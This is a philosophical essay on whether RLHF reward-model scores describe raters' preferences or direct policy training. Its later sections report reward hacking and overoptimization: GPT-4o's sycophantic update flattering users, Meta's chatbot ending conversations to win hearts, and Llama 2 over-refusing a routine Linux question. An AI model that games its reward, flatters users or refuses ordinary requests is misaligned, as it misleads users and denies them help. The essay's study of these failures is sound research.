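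Shea reaches a similar conclusion about ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn to sort objects into categories. Its output has both descriptive content (the object is of type A) and directive content (put the object in box A). An earlier layer represents which known example the object matches. That layer has only descriptive content, because no particular action explains its contribution.

In the filter, the score is more like that earlier layer. Suppose other developers want to collect bad replies to teach a program to recognize them. They can run the same reward model and keep the reply with the *lower* score. The score for A still has to predict raters' preferences accurately, but now it leads the program to delete A. The two filters differ only after scoring, when the program compares the scores and marks each reply "keep" or "delete", so the mark is a better candidate for directive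 content than the score.

The score has a more lasting effect when developers use it to train a policy. Training changes how likely the policy is to write replies like A, and that change remains even if developers later delete the score.

Each use of the score needs its own verdict, rather than one directive content that covers them all, such as "record a hit, or keep A, or make A more likely". Marc Artiga has argued that Millikan's theory commits her to something like this combined content, because any descriptive representation is supposed to prompt some range of behaviours and so would always direct its consumer to do one of them. Artiga finds that implausible. Shea replies that such a long list of alternatives is unlikely to explain why any particular behaviour succeeds. For the reward model, listing the other two uses adds nothing to an explanation of how policy training works.

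### A pushmi-pullyu score?

When a score is used to train a policy, the natural proposal is that it is a pushmi-pullyu representation with the contents "raters prefer A" and "make A more likely". It would then closely resemble the hen's call. Developers want a policy whose replies people like, and making A more likely helps only if people like A, just as running to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food.

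A score that ranks A above B can give a false description and still have its directive satisfied. This happens if raters prefer B but training makes A more common, just as a hen can call by mistake and all her chicks still come. The description can also be true while the directive is unsatisfied, for example if raters prefer A but a bug stops the algorithm from changing the policy.

The algorithm uses the score in a fixed calculation. It doesn't store "make whatever raters prefer more likely" as a separate goal, which it could weigh against others or combine with different facts. This counts against the objection that only the algorithm has directive content, because it in effect contains that instruction, while the score merely supplies the fact that raters prefer A. The hen's food call would lose its directive content too if chicks' general tendency to run towards such calls counted as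 a separate instruction.

The arithmetic of training poses a more serious problem. Common algorithms compare a reply's score with either the average for several replies to the same prompt or a critic's prediction, so a high score alone doesn't make a reply more likely. Suppose the policy writes four replies, including A, and the algorithm subtracts their average score from each score. A's score is 2.1 in every row below.

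| Scores of the other three replies | Average of all four | A's score minus the average | Direct effect on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 | +1.3 | More likely |
| 0.4, 3.0, 2.9 | 2.1 | 0 | None |
| 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.7 | Less likely |

So a score of 2.1 doesn't by itself mean "make A more likely". It doesn't by itself mean "raters prefer A" either, because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A's lead over the average score is a much better candidate for both meanings. A positive lead describes raters as tending to prefer A to what the policy usually writes for that prompt, and it directs the algorithm to make A more likely. The proposal works for this lead, and it applies to the score only as one of the numbers that determine the lead.

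Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, says it isn't clear what determines whether a representation instructs its consumer to perform an action or only describes the action as having a certain value. In policy training, the raw score is more like a description of value, because the algorithm has not yet compared A with the alternatives. Once the algorithm has subtracted the average, the result is more like an instruction, because its sign determines whether to raise or lower A's probability.

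The lead could also gain a further descriptive content, as the command to raise an arm does. Suppose engineers use the replies with positive leads to forecast how long the trained policy's replies will be, so that they can buy enough hardware. If warm replies are longer than blunt ones, their plan succeeds only if the policy comes to write more replies like A. The lead would then both describe what the policy will write and direct the training that brings it about, so it would resemble an intention more than a food call.

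### Which system, and whose functions?

These verdicts apply to the reward model, the training algorithm and the policy taken as one system. If we consider the reward model alone, its only output is a number, which another system uses to make A more likely. The number then keeps only its descriptive content.

Where we draw the boundary of the system depends on what we want to explain. We need the whole arrangement, including the effects of the scores on the policy, to explain why a policy has become warmer. The network and its training are enough to explain how the reward model predicts what next week's raters will prefer. The score can therefore be a prediction in the smaller system and part of a directive in the larger one. The directive content still doesn't belong to the reward model in isolation. A blueprint also has directive content, so having it doesn't settle whether a system wants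 anything.

A machine's functions most obviously come from its designers and its training. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) examines Fred Dretske's view that an agent has to acquire its behaviour by learning. In one example, a bird learns to peck when it is in a visual state that goes with red pellets, because the pellets are good to eat. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design couldn't establish the same connection between state and behaviour. One answer is that a thermostat would then count as an agent, since its makers gave it an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating.

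Butlin accepts the learning requirement but argues that it isn't enough. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by adjusting its weights during training. It developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas and caused it to choose the label "panda", so it meets Dretske's conditions. But it doesn't pursue a goal, because its training supplied the correct label for each picture and the labels it chose had no effect on which picture came next. It has the function of classifying pictures, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but neither is an agent.

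According to Butlin, systems that learn by reinforcement are different because their outputs affect their later inputs. They can learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a larger one later. The usual learning rules credit the earlier action with the later reward. Butlin calls the resulting behaviour instrumental and counts systems capable of it as agents.

A reward model learns as AlexNet did, with the rater's choice as the correct label. By Butlin's criteria, its function is to predict raters' choices, and it has no goals. The policy is a better candidate for having goals. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and training can favour an opening because of the finished reply's score. The case is weaker if the algorithm treats a whole reply as a single action with an immediate reward, since the policy then has no later reward to work towards.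 Either way, the learning that might create goals happens in the policy, which is trained on the reward model's scores.

Designers and training usually give a reward model the same function, but they give it different functions in the earlier case, where a programmer accidentally swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the dataset. Suppose raters preferred A to B, and the resulting network scores B above A. If the network's function comes from training alone, the score correctly represents that raters rejected B. If its function comes from the designers, the score wrongly represents that raters preferred B.

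The designers' version better explains what happens next. The policy's training algorithm treats high scores as favourable, so it makes B more common, and people dislike the result. On an account based on consumers, such as Millikan's, this mismatch matters because the algorithm, in which nobody swapped anything, can do its job only if high scores go with replies that raters prefer. So how a system uses the score can determine what counts as an error, even when the score's training history suggests otherwise.

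Developers may also give reward models functions by choosing which ones to copy. A ready-made reward model, such as the one in *Rufus-Air*, does not learn from the policy it helps to train. But if developers keep copying the reward models that lead to good policies and abandon the others, such models persist partly because they have guided policies well. Guiding policies would then be close to a proper function in Millikan's sense, and a directive one. A reward model that one team builds and uses only once has no such history, so its directive function would have to come from the team's intentions.

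### Running a predictor in reverse

A change of use can also affect the states inside a predictor. Shea describes a neural network model called SINBAD, which Dan Ryder developed. The network learns statistical regularities in its input until individual cells respond to the underlying causes, such as particular kinds of thing. If the causes that two cells respond to often occur together, activity in one cell comes to activate the other, even when the other gets no sensory input. At this stage the network fills in what is probably there, and its cells have descriptive content.

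Ryder shows that the same network can run in reverse. With the sensory input switched off, one cell becomes the target, and the rest of the network settles into values that would produce it. If the target is hot water, the network might activate the cell for turning the left-hand tap, which can then drive a movement. The cells keep the connections they acquired while learning to predict, but Shea interprets them as having directive content in this mode.

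Rats may do something similar. In a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, a place cell fires when the rat is in a certain spot. To illustrate, Shea supposes that the cell for the next spot on a route, y, becomes active as a target, and that the rat moves to reduce the difference between that cell's activity and the activity for its present position. The same cell would then mean "I am at y" at one time and "move to y" at another.

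In ordinary policy training, the reward model runs forwards, as it does in the accuracy test, rather than in reverse with a high score as its target. It takes in a reply and outputs a score, and the training algorithm needs nothing else from it. If a unit in the network responds to warmth, its value reflects how warm the policy's reply is, not how warm the reply should be.

Developers could come closer to what Ryder describes by fixing a high score as the target and working backwards through the reward model to find features of a reply that would produce it. The unit for warmth would then settle at the level the target requires. If developers used that level to write the reply, the unit would have directive content by Shea's definition, even though its weights had not changed. In ordinary training, only the reward model's output helps direct the policy, and what happens inside the reward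 model remains descriptive.

### How tightly a signal controls behaviour

Other philosophers explain directive content using signalling games, which are simple mathematical models in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. David Lewis, who developed the approach, distinguished signals by whether the receiver has to deliberate. Someone ordered to "attack by sea" can carry out the order, whereas someone who hears that the British are coming still has to decide what to do. Simon Huttegger's model includes this possibility of deliberation. On such accounts, a signal is directive if the receiver always responds to it the same way.

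Kevin Zollman's version, as Shea describes it, counts a signal as descriptive if it reveals more about the world than about the receiver's act, and as directive if it reveals more about the act. Brian Skyrms, by contrast, accepts that every signal has both kinds of content.

We can apply Zollman's comparison to a reward model by measuring information in bits. Suppose a pair's first reply is the rater's choice half the time, and the higher score goes to the chosen reply 75% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The ranking then carries

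1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.19 bits

of information about the rater's choice. A filter that always keeps the higher-scoring reply makes the ranking a perfect guide to what the filter will do, so the ranking carries a full bit about the act. The same is true of a training algorithm that compares just these two replies and pushes the policy towards the one with the higher score. In the accuracy test, however, the ranking carries no information about whether the program records a hit, because the probability of a hit is 75% whichever reply is ahead.

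By this measure, the ranking is descriptive in the accuracy test and mainly directive in the filter and in policy training. A perfect reward model would carry one bit about the rater's choice and one bit about the act, so it would be equally descriptive and directive. But if it became less accurate, it would count as more purely directive, even if the algorithm responded to it in the same way. This is odd, because a faulty thermometer doesn't direct a heating system more than an accurate one does. Shea accepts that such differences tend to accompany the distinction between descriptive and directive content, but thinks the distinction shouldn't be based on them.

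### Ward's test

Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a state that shapes behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through *different* behaviours. This seems to reverse the idea that directive signals control behaviour tightly. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, a neighbour's door or her own garden, and her intention helps to explain how she would get it in each case. If a state can produce its outcome in only one way, an ordinary account of causes and effects is enough to explain the behaviour.

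Ward calls the second kind of state a trigger. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen, but it would be strange to say that they represent a command to do so. A motoneuron, a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle, makes the muscle contract without commanding it to. She says the same of the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The angle of its spinning arms controls a valve, but only through one series of mechanical links.

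The bee's dance passes the test because the flight that takes a bee to the nectar depends on the wind. Ward requires only that a state could produce its outcome in different ways, not that it ever does. She also requires the state to make a specific contribution, meaning that fine changes in the state should lead to fine changes in the outcome. This rules out the brain states that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, since they help with many actions and don't represent throwing.

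Ward lists Lewis, Huttegger, Zollman, Martínez and Klein, and Butlin among those who hold that a representation is more directive the tighter its connection to behaviour. Her view conflicts with theirs less than it seems to, because on her reading they assume that a signal is a representation and ask what kind of content it has, whereas she asks whether a directive state is a representation at all. If tight control were enough to make it one, the heart would count as commanding the blood. She also suggests that the connection they have in mind might be with a distant outcome, as when a bee's dance is closely connected with arriving at the nectar but only loosely with any particular wing movement.

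### Is the score a mere trigger?

In policy training, the state to test is reply A's lead over the average score, together with the reply itself, since a lead of 1.3 doesn't specify which reply to make more likely. The outcome is that the policy becomes more likely to write A. The lead contributes specifically to this outcome, because a slightly larger lead increases that likelihood slightly more. The remaining question is whether the lead can produce the outcome through different behaviours.

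Described coarsely, the algorithm does only one thing. It always uses the same formula to change the policy's weights in a direction that makes A more likely, in proportion to the lead. Under this description, the lead is a trigger, like the angle of the governor's arms.

If we describe the algorithm in fine detail, it hardly ever does the same thing twice, because the weights it has to change, and by how much, depend on the weights the policy already has. The same lead for the same reply would produce very different changes in different policies. On this description, the lead produces its outcome in many ways and is therefore a representation.

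Ward recognizes that, with a fine enough description of behaviour, even her triggers would count as representations, since a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute and a motoneuron can release its chemical signal at different points on the muscle. One possible reply she gives is that the purpose of the explanation determines which behaviours count as different. A developer comparing reward models might count all updates to the policy as the same behaviour, while a researcher tracing where the policy stores its politeness would not. But then the lead is a representation in one study and a trigger in another, which Ward admits is a potential drawback.

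Ward also suggests counting two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them as different. The training algorithm applies one formula to whatever weights it finds, so by this test the lead would seem to be a trigger. But a bee might also correct for wind by a single simple rule, and Ward wants the dance to pass the test. She doesn't say what it would take for a consumer to treat two behaviours as different.

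Another way to count is to treat two behaviours as different if exchanging them would prevent the outcome. A bee that flew in a strong crosswind as it would in still air would miss the nectar, but a motoneuron that released its signal at slightly different points would still contract the muscle. Policy updates are like the bee's flights, because if developers applied the changes meant for one policy to another with unrelated weights, there would be no reason to expect A to become more likely. Counted this way, the lead isn't a mere trigger in policy training, but it probably is one in the filter, where the program keeps A in the same way every time and has nothing to adjust for.

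This way of counting doesn't remove the problem entirely. Raising a heart rate from 80 to 90 beats a minute usually makes little difference, but a sleeper's heart rate wouldn't be enough for a sprinter. The heart is still a trigger if the outcome is that blood goes round, but it starts to look more like the bee if the outcome is that the body gets enough oxygen for whatever it is doing. How we classify the lead could similarly depend on how we describe its outcome.

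A representation also probably doesn't have to pass a test of this kind. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that Shea's theory attributes representations to systems too simple to have them, because these systems have no internal model they can use independently of what is happening around them. In a reply to reviewers that shares the book's title, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers that such independence makes representations easier to detect but isn't what makes them representations. Similarly, physicists need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, even though what the theory describes is also present on Earth.

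On that view, the lead could have directive content even if it were as rigid as the governor, as long as making A more likely helped to explain how the whole system performs its function. Ward accepts that her test would disqualify many of the motor commands that neuroscientists call representations, and she considers this a strength. But the test applies only to directive states, so even if A's lead were merely a trigger for changing the policy, it could still be wrong about what raters prefer.

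## What happens when a policy is optimized against the predictor

A score can mispredict what raters prefer and still change what a policy writes. How much it changes the policy depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### One round of training

In each round, the policy writes replies and the reward model scores them, but the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each score before it changes the policy's weights. The penalty is larger the more the policy's probability of writing that reply has grown since training began, and its overall size depends on β. Replies with a high total become likelier, and the next round starts from the changed policy. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the total for a single reply as

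r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write a reply, the penalty is β ln 2, or 0.69β. If it has become half as likely, the penalty turns into a bonus of the same size. The average of the logarithm over all the replies the policy might write is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where the sum runs over every possible reply y. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. Averaging the totals therefore gives the usual objective, the expected score minus β times the KL divergence.

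Suppose the only possible replies are the warm one, A, which scores 1.2, and the blunt one, B, which scores 0.4. The starting policy writes each half the time, and β is 0.5. Once training has raised A's probability to 0.6, A's total is 1.2 − 0.5 ln(0.6/0.5), or 1.11, and B's is 0.4 − 0.5 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.51. Because A's total is higher, the algorithm keeps making A more likely. When A's probability reaches 0.83, both totals are 0.945, and changing the probabilities further gains nothing.

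In this two-reply case, the best policy gives A a probability of σ(0.8/β), where 0.8 is A's lead. This probability is 0.83 when β is 0.5 and 0.9997 when β is 0.1. The table shows why the best policy differs between the two values of β.

| Probability of A | Expected score | KL | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.24 | **0.95** | 1.04 |
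| 0.9997 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 | **1.13** |

With β at 1, the best policy would write A 69% of the time, the same share of raters that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts will choose A. With a smaller β, the best policy would hardly ever write B, even though the formula still predicts that about three in ten raters would prefer it.

The scores stay at 1.2 and 0.4 throughout training, and the calculation would be the same if 70% of raters actually preferred B. In that case, training with β at 0.5 would raise the average score from 0.80 to 1.07 but cut the share of replies that match what most raters prefer from 50% to 17%.

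### Which side changes

Suppose a reward model scores response A above response B. If a rater picks B, training the reward model lowers A's score relative to B's to fit that choice. Training a policy against the reward model instead makes the policy less likely to write B again, while the scores stay the same.

The score is still a forecast during policy training, even though nothing in that training can count as evidence against it. People often hold a forecast fixed while they fit something else to it. A builder who sets the height of a jetty by a tide table changes the drawings to fit the table, but the table was still wrong if the water later rises above the jetty.

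Policy training removes any sign that the predictor is mistaken. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a common working rule in reinforcement learning, that a model is improving as long as its reward keeps rising. They argue that RLHF gives no guarantee of this, because developers fit the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the result in separate steps with separate measures. One of their examples is a version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a computer program. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers estimate the score from limited comparisons and then optimize it "as if it were the objective".

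### Why a good predictor can become a bad guide

A reward model can pass every test on the starting policy's replies and still mislead a policy trained on its scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three replies. The starting policy writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus a contribution from an irrelevant feature.

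Suppose this feature adds 0.4 to the third reply's score and nothing to the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst reply has the highest score. Fewer than 4 in 100 random pairs of the starting policy's replies would compare the third reply with one of the others, so the predictor would look excellent in a test on such pairs. The formula for the best policy gives the following results.

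| Policy | Share of the third reply | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimization mostly moves probability from the second reply to the first, which is a real improvement. As β falls further, the third reply gets most of the probability. The average score rises with every row, but acceptability peaks and then drops well below its starting value. This is overoptimization, and it happens even though the reward model doesn't change.

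*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimized policy's replies. In the paper's example, the gap opens because training the policy changes which of the reward model's predictions matter. If the reward model scores a very rare reply too highly, the mistake has almost no effect until training on that score makes the reply common.

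Not every error in a reward model makes optimizing against it harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every reply's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring reply does no harm. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can improve steadily, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover as optimization continues. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the replies that optimization makes common.

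### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge replies at every stage of optimization would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

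They measured how far the optimized policy had moved by d = √KL and fitted two curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the methods, and b is unrelated to the penalty β. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

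The gold score fell less when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. A proxy that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and adding one had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may favour ever longer ones, even past the point where length stops helping. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average,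 so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gain in gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192.

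This peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because ln M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992). In their theory, the KL divergence from the starting policy that developers should allow also grows with the logarithm of M. Allowing less misses possible gains, and allowing more risks overoptimization.

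Neither study used human raters, so neither measures how far human ratings would have fallen. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the scores, but it leaves out the other effects of training.

Similar curves appear even when developers train the policy directly on raters' choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate scoring network.

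### Hearts and goodbyes

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In tests, the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

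It is less clear whether a learned predictor was involved. Users had not rated the new replies the model wrote during training, so OpenAI presumably needed a way to estimate how users would react, and a reward model is the usual tool. But OpenAI does not describe how it turned the ratings into rewards.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They first tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized directly for hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tried those versions on them.

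They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart score had, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on the heart score | Change in hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot with the highest weight became more cheerful but sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and once repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the lower weight.

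The predictor had learned a real pattern. Messages with "bye" in its training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users tend to give hearts as they finish a conversation. Goodbyes and hearts may therefore have occurred together because both come at the end of a pleasant chat, in which case saying goodbye earlier wouldn't bring more hearts. The live test can't settle this, because the rise in hearts could have come mostly from the warmer tone.

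The model predicted more hearts, and the number of hearts did rise, so this is not a clear case of overoptimization as Gao and colleagues measured it. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking because they care about whether users are satisfied, and a heart is only a rough sign of that.

The researchers had a similar problem with refusals. The predictor gave low scores to replies that rightly turned down a request. These scores were accurate about users, who rarely give a refusal a heart, but they were a poor guide to how the chatbot should behave. Removing such examples from the predictor's training data helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of them in and relied on the safety score to counteract the effect.

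### Asking the raters again

If the score mispredicts what raters prefer, developers can ask raters to compare more replies. In the two-reply example, suppose the policy now writes A 83% of the time, and 70% of raters who compare the two replies choose B. Refitting the reward model to their choices gives B a score lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the developers then retrain the policy from its original starting point, with β still at 0.5, it will write B 84% of the time.

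The new comparisons should include replies from the new policy. In the three-reply example, raters would seldom see the third reply from the starting policy, but they would see it constantly from the policy trained with β at 0.02. Lambert writes that developers generally assume comparisons work best on replies from the current family of models, although the evidence for this is not well documented. He mentions that Llama 2's developers collected data in 14 stages.

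In some runs, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning and then let the agent keep learning from the resulting predictor. A program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward replaced the human raters. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so the ball went back and forth endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and there were no further comparisons to correct it. They concluded that developers should collect human feedback throughout training rather than all at once.

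Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much retraining should help. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and refit the reward model before each one, every round contributes (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

which is higher than the result of a single round by b·d·ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each extra round helps less. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work by Wolf and colleagues that found the same general pattern. Repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, and the benefits shrank from one round to the next.

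Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Chen and colleagues had a language model read replies from successive stages of a policy's training and describe what had changed. They found that a policy trained with one open reward model had changed in ways its developers would have wanted, but had also become more willing to discuss illegal acts. Developers who checked only for the behaviour they intended could have missed this, and would then have had no reason to ask raters about it.

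### Where developers place the mistake

A policy that writes A 83% of the time because A scores higher is doing what its training rewards, although the phrase "reward hacking" suggests that it has cheated. When developers find that raters dislike A, they refit the reward model to lower A's score rather than conclude that the raters are wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise advises checking a finished system against new human judgments, because a high score is not enough.

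This is what we would expect if the score is still a prediction of raters' preferences while the policy trains on it. If the score instead defined what the developers wanted, any high-scoring reply would automatically be a success, and there would be no point in asking raters about it. The limit on how far the policy may move also makes sense if the score is a prediction. On Aouad and colleagues' account, the limit should be tighter when the score is based on fewer comparisons. Someone who knows what she wants has no reason to pursue it less because few people were asked about it. But developers also keep a policy close to its starting point for other reasons, such as preserving its fluency, so the limit alone is weak evidence that the score is a prediction.

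But raters' preferences are not the standard for every reward. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score replies higher if they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI removed the reward from training in response. It does not say that the reward predicted raters' choices. If the reward's only purpose was the stated one of producing a certain style, its fault was encouraging the wrong style rather than mispredicting raters. A reward model's score is judged against raters' preferences because developers built the model to predict them and keep correcting it when it fails.

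A frozen reward model can still be wrong about raters, but its errors go uncorrected. If most raters came to prefer B, regular retraining would lead the policy to write B. Without retraining, the policy keeps writing A 83% of the time. An observer who saw only the scores and the policy's replies would see the replies change to fit the scores and never the reverse, as a shopper's purchases follow his list. She could not tell from this whether the scores were forecasts or instructions. She would have to find out what the developers built the reward model to do, or whether they would change it if they learned that raters now preferred B.

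More training would not expose the error. If the developers lowered β from 0.5 to 0.1, A's share would rise from 83% to 99.97% without any new evidence that anyone preferred it.

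## Whether being optimized against makes a predictor want something

While a policy trains against a frozen reward model, its replies change to fit the model's scoring, which stays fixed. Someone could conclude from this, through an argument with five premises, that the reward model has come to want the replies it scores highly.

1. While the policy trains, the way the reward model scores replies stays fixed.
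2. The training algorithm changes the policy so that its replies score higher.
3. When a reply scores low, the algorithm treats this as a fault in the reply and not in the score.
4. A state plays the role of a desire if it stays fixed while other things change to match it, and any mismatch counts as a fault in those other things.
5. A system that contains a state with the role of a desire has that desire.

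Therefore the reward model wants high-scoring replies.

Anyone who thinks a state is a desire because of what it does, rather than what it is made of, should take this argument seriously. The argument includes no claims about brains or feelings, and it doesn't require any change to the reward model's weights.

The first three premises are true of ordinary policy training. Developers sometimes decide the score is wrong when they find that raters dislike high-scoring replies. But the third premise is only about the algorithm, which never treats the score as wrong.

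The argument fails at premise 4 because that premise doesn't require the state to do anything to bring about the match. My desire for tea moves me to put the kettle on. A tuning fork meets every condition in premise 4 but doesn't want anything. It stays at the same pitch while a violinist tightens a string to match it, and if the two differ, the string is the one out of tune.

A defender could answer that a tuning fork doesn't represent anything, whereas a reward model makes predictions. So the premise needs testing on things that do represent the world.

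### Four other cases

Suppose a program alters the pixels in a photograph of a dog a little at a time, keeping the changes that raise the probability an image classifier gives to "cat", until that probability reaches 99%. The program always responds to a low probability by changing the picture, and it leaves the classifier fixed. The final picture may still look like a dog to everyone who sees it, in which case the classifier is wrong.

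The classifier hasn't gained a goal. The person who ran the program wanted a picture that the classifier would call a cat before the program even started. If anything new has a goal, it is the program and the classifier together, since they could reach the same result from many different photographs.

Now suppose a second program uses the same classifier at the same time to make pictures of cats score *low* on "cat". If being optimized against gave the classifier a desire, it would want pictures to score both high and low on "cat". A person's conflicting desires interfere with each other, as when someone who wants both to eat cake and to lose weight hesitates outside a bakery. But the classifier does the same calculation for both programs, and neither request affects the other. If the classifier wants cats only when the first program uses it, then the desire depends on the program as well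 as the classifier.

A firm that makes kettles surveys its customers and builds a statistical model to predict how they would rate any design. Its engineers then redesign the kettle until the predicted rating is nine out of ten, and the result is green with a long spout. Because the firm already wanted to sell kettles, it now has the goal of making green ones with long spouts. The statistical model gained no goal, just as a doctor's record of a patient's cravings has no cravings of its own. This is easy to miss because the model is about people who do want things.

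Suppose a firm makes green kettles because a model predicts that customers will rate them highly. If the firm learned that the model was wrong, it would drop the green kettles. But if it paid its engineers a bonus for every point of predicted rating, they might keep making green kettles even after customers began to complain. So people whose rewards depend on a model's predictions can acquire the goal of raising those predictions. In RLHF, the policy is in the engineers' position because its reward depends on the reward model's predictions.

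The detective's notebook is a similar case. When a second man takes it to the shops as his own list, it becomes an instruction, but the man is the one with the goal of buying butter. If he loses interest and goes home, the notebook does nothing to get the butter bought.

A thermometer wired into a thermostat is the hardest of these cases, because once the system is running, nobody has to do anything. If the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the heater comes on and stays on until the room is warm enough. If anything gained a goal, it is the combined system of thermometer, dial, switch and heater. The thermometer's reading only tracks the room's temperature, while the setting on the dial stays fixed.

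This exposes an ambiguity in premise 1. In a frozen reward model, the rule that links each reply to a score stays fixed, but the scores of the policy's latest replies go up and down. A thermometer's reading also goes up and down under a fixed rule, since the same temperature always gives the same reading. That rule makes the thermometer a usable instrument without giving it a target. In policy training, the target comes from the algorithm, which adjusts the policy to raise its scores as far as the penalty for changing the policy allows.

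A reward model can rank the warm reply, A, above the blunt one, B, without favouring A, just as a thermometer ranks 25 °C above 17 °C without favouring heat. If someone connected the thermometer to a heater with no upper limit, the system would make the room as hot as it could, and with a cooler instead, it would make the room as cold as it could. Developers can likewise search for the replies that a reward model scores lowest, although the words "reward" and "score" make the top of its scale sound like the end it must favour.

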